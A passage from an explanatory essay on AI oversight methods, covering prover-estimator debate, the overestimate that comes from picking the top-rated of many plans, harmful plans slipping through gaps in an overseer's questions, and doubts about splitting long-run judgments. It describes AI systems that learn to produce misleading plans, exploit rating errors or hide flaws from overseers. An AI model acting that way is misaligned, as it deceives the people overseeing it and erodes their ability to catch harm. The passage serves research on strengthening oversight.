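*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent does not have to find the fault. One AI, the prover, splits its answer into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. A person judges the last subclaim. The prover gains points for correctly identifying an error in the probabilities and loses points for getting the direction wrong.

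Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither the estimator nor the prover knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true and still say that the argument as a whole fails. If the prover picks one and says 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. So on average the prover gains nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't locate itself.

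Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against wrong arguments, using not much more computation than the prover. For an honest prover to win with a correct argument, it must also be able to answer every subclaim that might come up, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

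Suppose 20 of 30 studies find that free nursery places help children, and each of the 20 has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. The majority disappears only if at least five of them are wrong, and the chance of that is at most 20 percent, even if the studies tend to be wrong together. If a conclusion instead needs ten steps that each have a 5 percent chance of being wrong, its chance of failing could be as high as 50 percent. Carlsmith's argument about AI is less stable in this way because it needs all six of its premises to hold. The method rejects even correct arguments if they are too unstable, so it would be safe but might approve few long-run plans.

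The number of subclaims at each step must also be small. Raising it from five to ten multiplies the computation in the proof by about 65,000. A version from July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem, which had relied on a faulty definition of stability. The theorem takes the person's judgment of the last subclaim as the truth, so while the method can stop an AI from hiding a fault in a long argument, it cannot correct people's mistaken beliefs about what a scheme will do in twenty years.

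### Picking the plan with the highest rating

An AI trained for high ratings learns to produce whatever its overseer rates highly, including plans that are worse than they look. The overseer may therefore be judging plans that were selected because they mislead, whereas forecasters do not usually face questions chosen because they will get them wrong. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about AI systems that do safety research. Training for human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so most of the remaining errors are ones they miss.

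To see how large the effect can be, suppose the true values of many plans follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The overseer's ratings are right on average but have random errors, also with a standard deviation of 10. Someone then picks the plan with the highest rating.

| Number of plans | Average rating of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Overestimate |
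|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 72 | 61 | 11 |
| 100 | 85 | 68 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 23 |

Choosing by rating still helps, since the top-rated of 1,000 plans is much better than a random one. The overseer's ratings of random plans are unbiased, but the rating of this top plan is 23 points too high. If splitting the question halved the random error, the top-rated plan would have a true value of about 79, and the overestimate would fall to about 7 points. Reducing noise is therefore especially valuable when choosing among many plans.

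A gap in the overseer's list of questions is more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 1,000 does serious harm in a way that none of the subquestions covers, and is rated 130 when its true value is 20. Such plans add only about 0.1 points to the overseer's average error, and a test on a few hundred random plans would probably miss them. An error that affected every plan equally would cancel when plans are compared, but this one raises only the harmful plans' ratings. If someone picks the highest-rated of 100 plans, there is a 10 percent chance that a harmful one is among them and wins. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63 percent, and with 10,000 a harmful plan is almost certain to win.

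Training repeatedly makes highly rated behaviour more likely, which has a similar effect to ranking thousands of finished plans. In the puzzle experiments, the AI was less likely to exploit the overseer's errors, because it only imitated the team's answers and did not search for answers that would score well. However, Christiano and colleagues suspect that in many important uses the AI would be trained to maximise a reward learned from the team.

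A second AI that looks for faults could make the gaps harder to exploit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability between the overseer and the AI. Success rates in all four games fell as the AI became stronger.

### Do long-run judgments split into easier ones?

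Christiano and colleagues expect amplification to work on complex tasks partly because human organisations often do much better than individuals. Copies of an AI should also be easier to organise than people, because they can work one after another when a task does not divide into parallel parts, and they have no careers or rivalries to distract them.

The comparison with organisations is imperfect because organisations learn from results. A firm that divides its work badly loses customers and can reorganise, but nobody finds out for decades whether the nursery question was split well. Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar concern about judging whether advanced AI is safe, because deploying it to find out could be catastrophic.

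They also doubt that splitting removes the hard judgments. One subquestion in a safety assessment might be how much an experiment on one AI reveals about another, and experts may disagree about that as much as about the original question. Splitting would still be useful if each part were easier to judge than the whole, but they regard whether this is so as an open question. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also says that researchers do not yet know which tasks split usefully.

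Their other objection concerns recomposition. Suppose an overseer starts with a 50 percent chance that an AI is secretly working against its developers, then reads ten papers whose results are each twice as likely if the AI is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to 1 in 1,025. If all ten rely on the same assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, it falls only to 1 in 3. An overseer who mistakenly treats the papers as independent would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300, even if every paper is correct about its own result. Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing method, including amplification and debate, handles this problem satisfactorily.

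Much depends on the claim that a split only has to help a little. If each of six rounds removed 10 percent of the remaining error, about half would be left, but if each round added 10 percent, the error would grow by 77 percent. The AI would learn from the worse answers just as readily, and without an outside measure of the right answer, the overseer could not easily tell whether the error was shrinking or growing. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on questions that experts can answer and novices cannot, and on finished research that is too recent for the AI to have seen. They also propose using groups of related events to test whether AI systems can combine forecasts whose errors are correlated.
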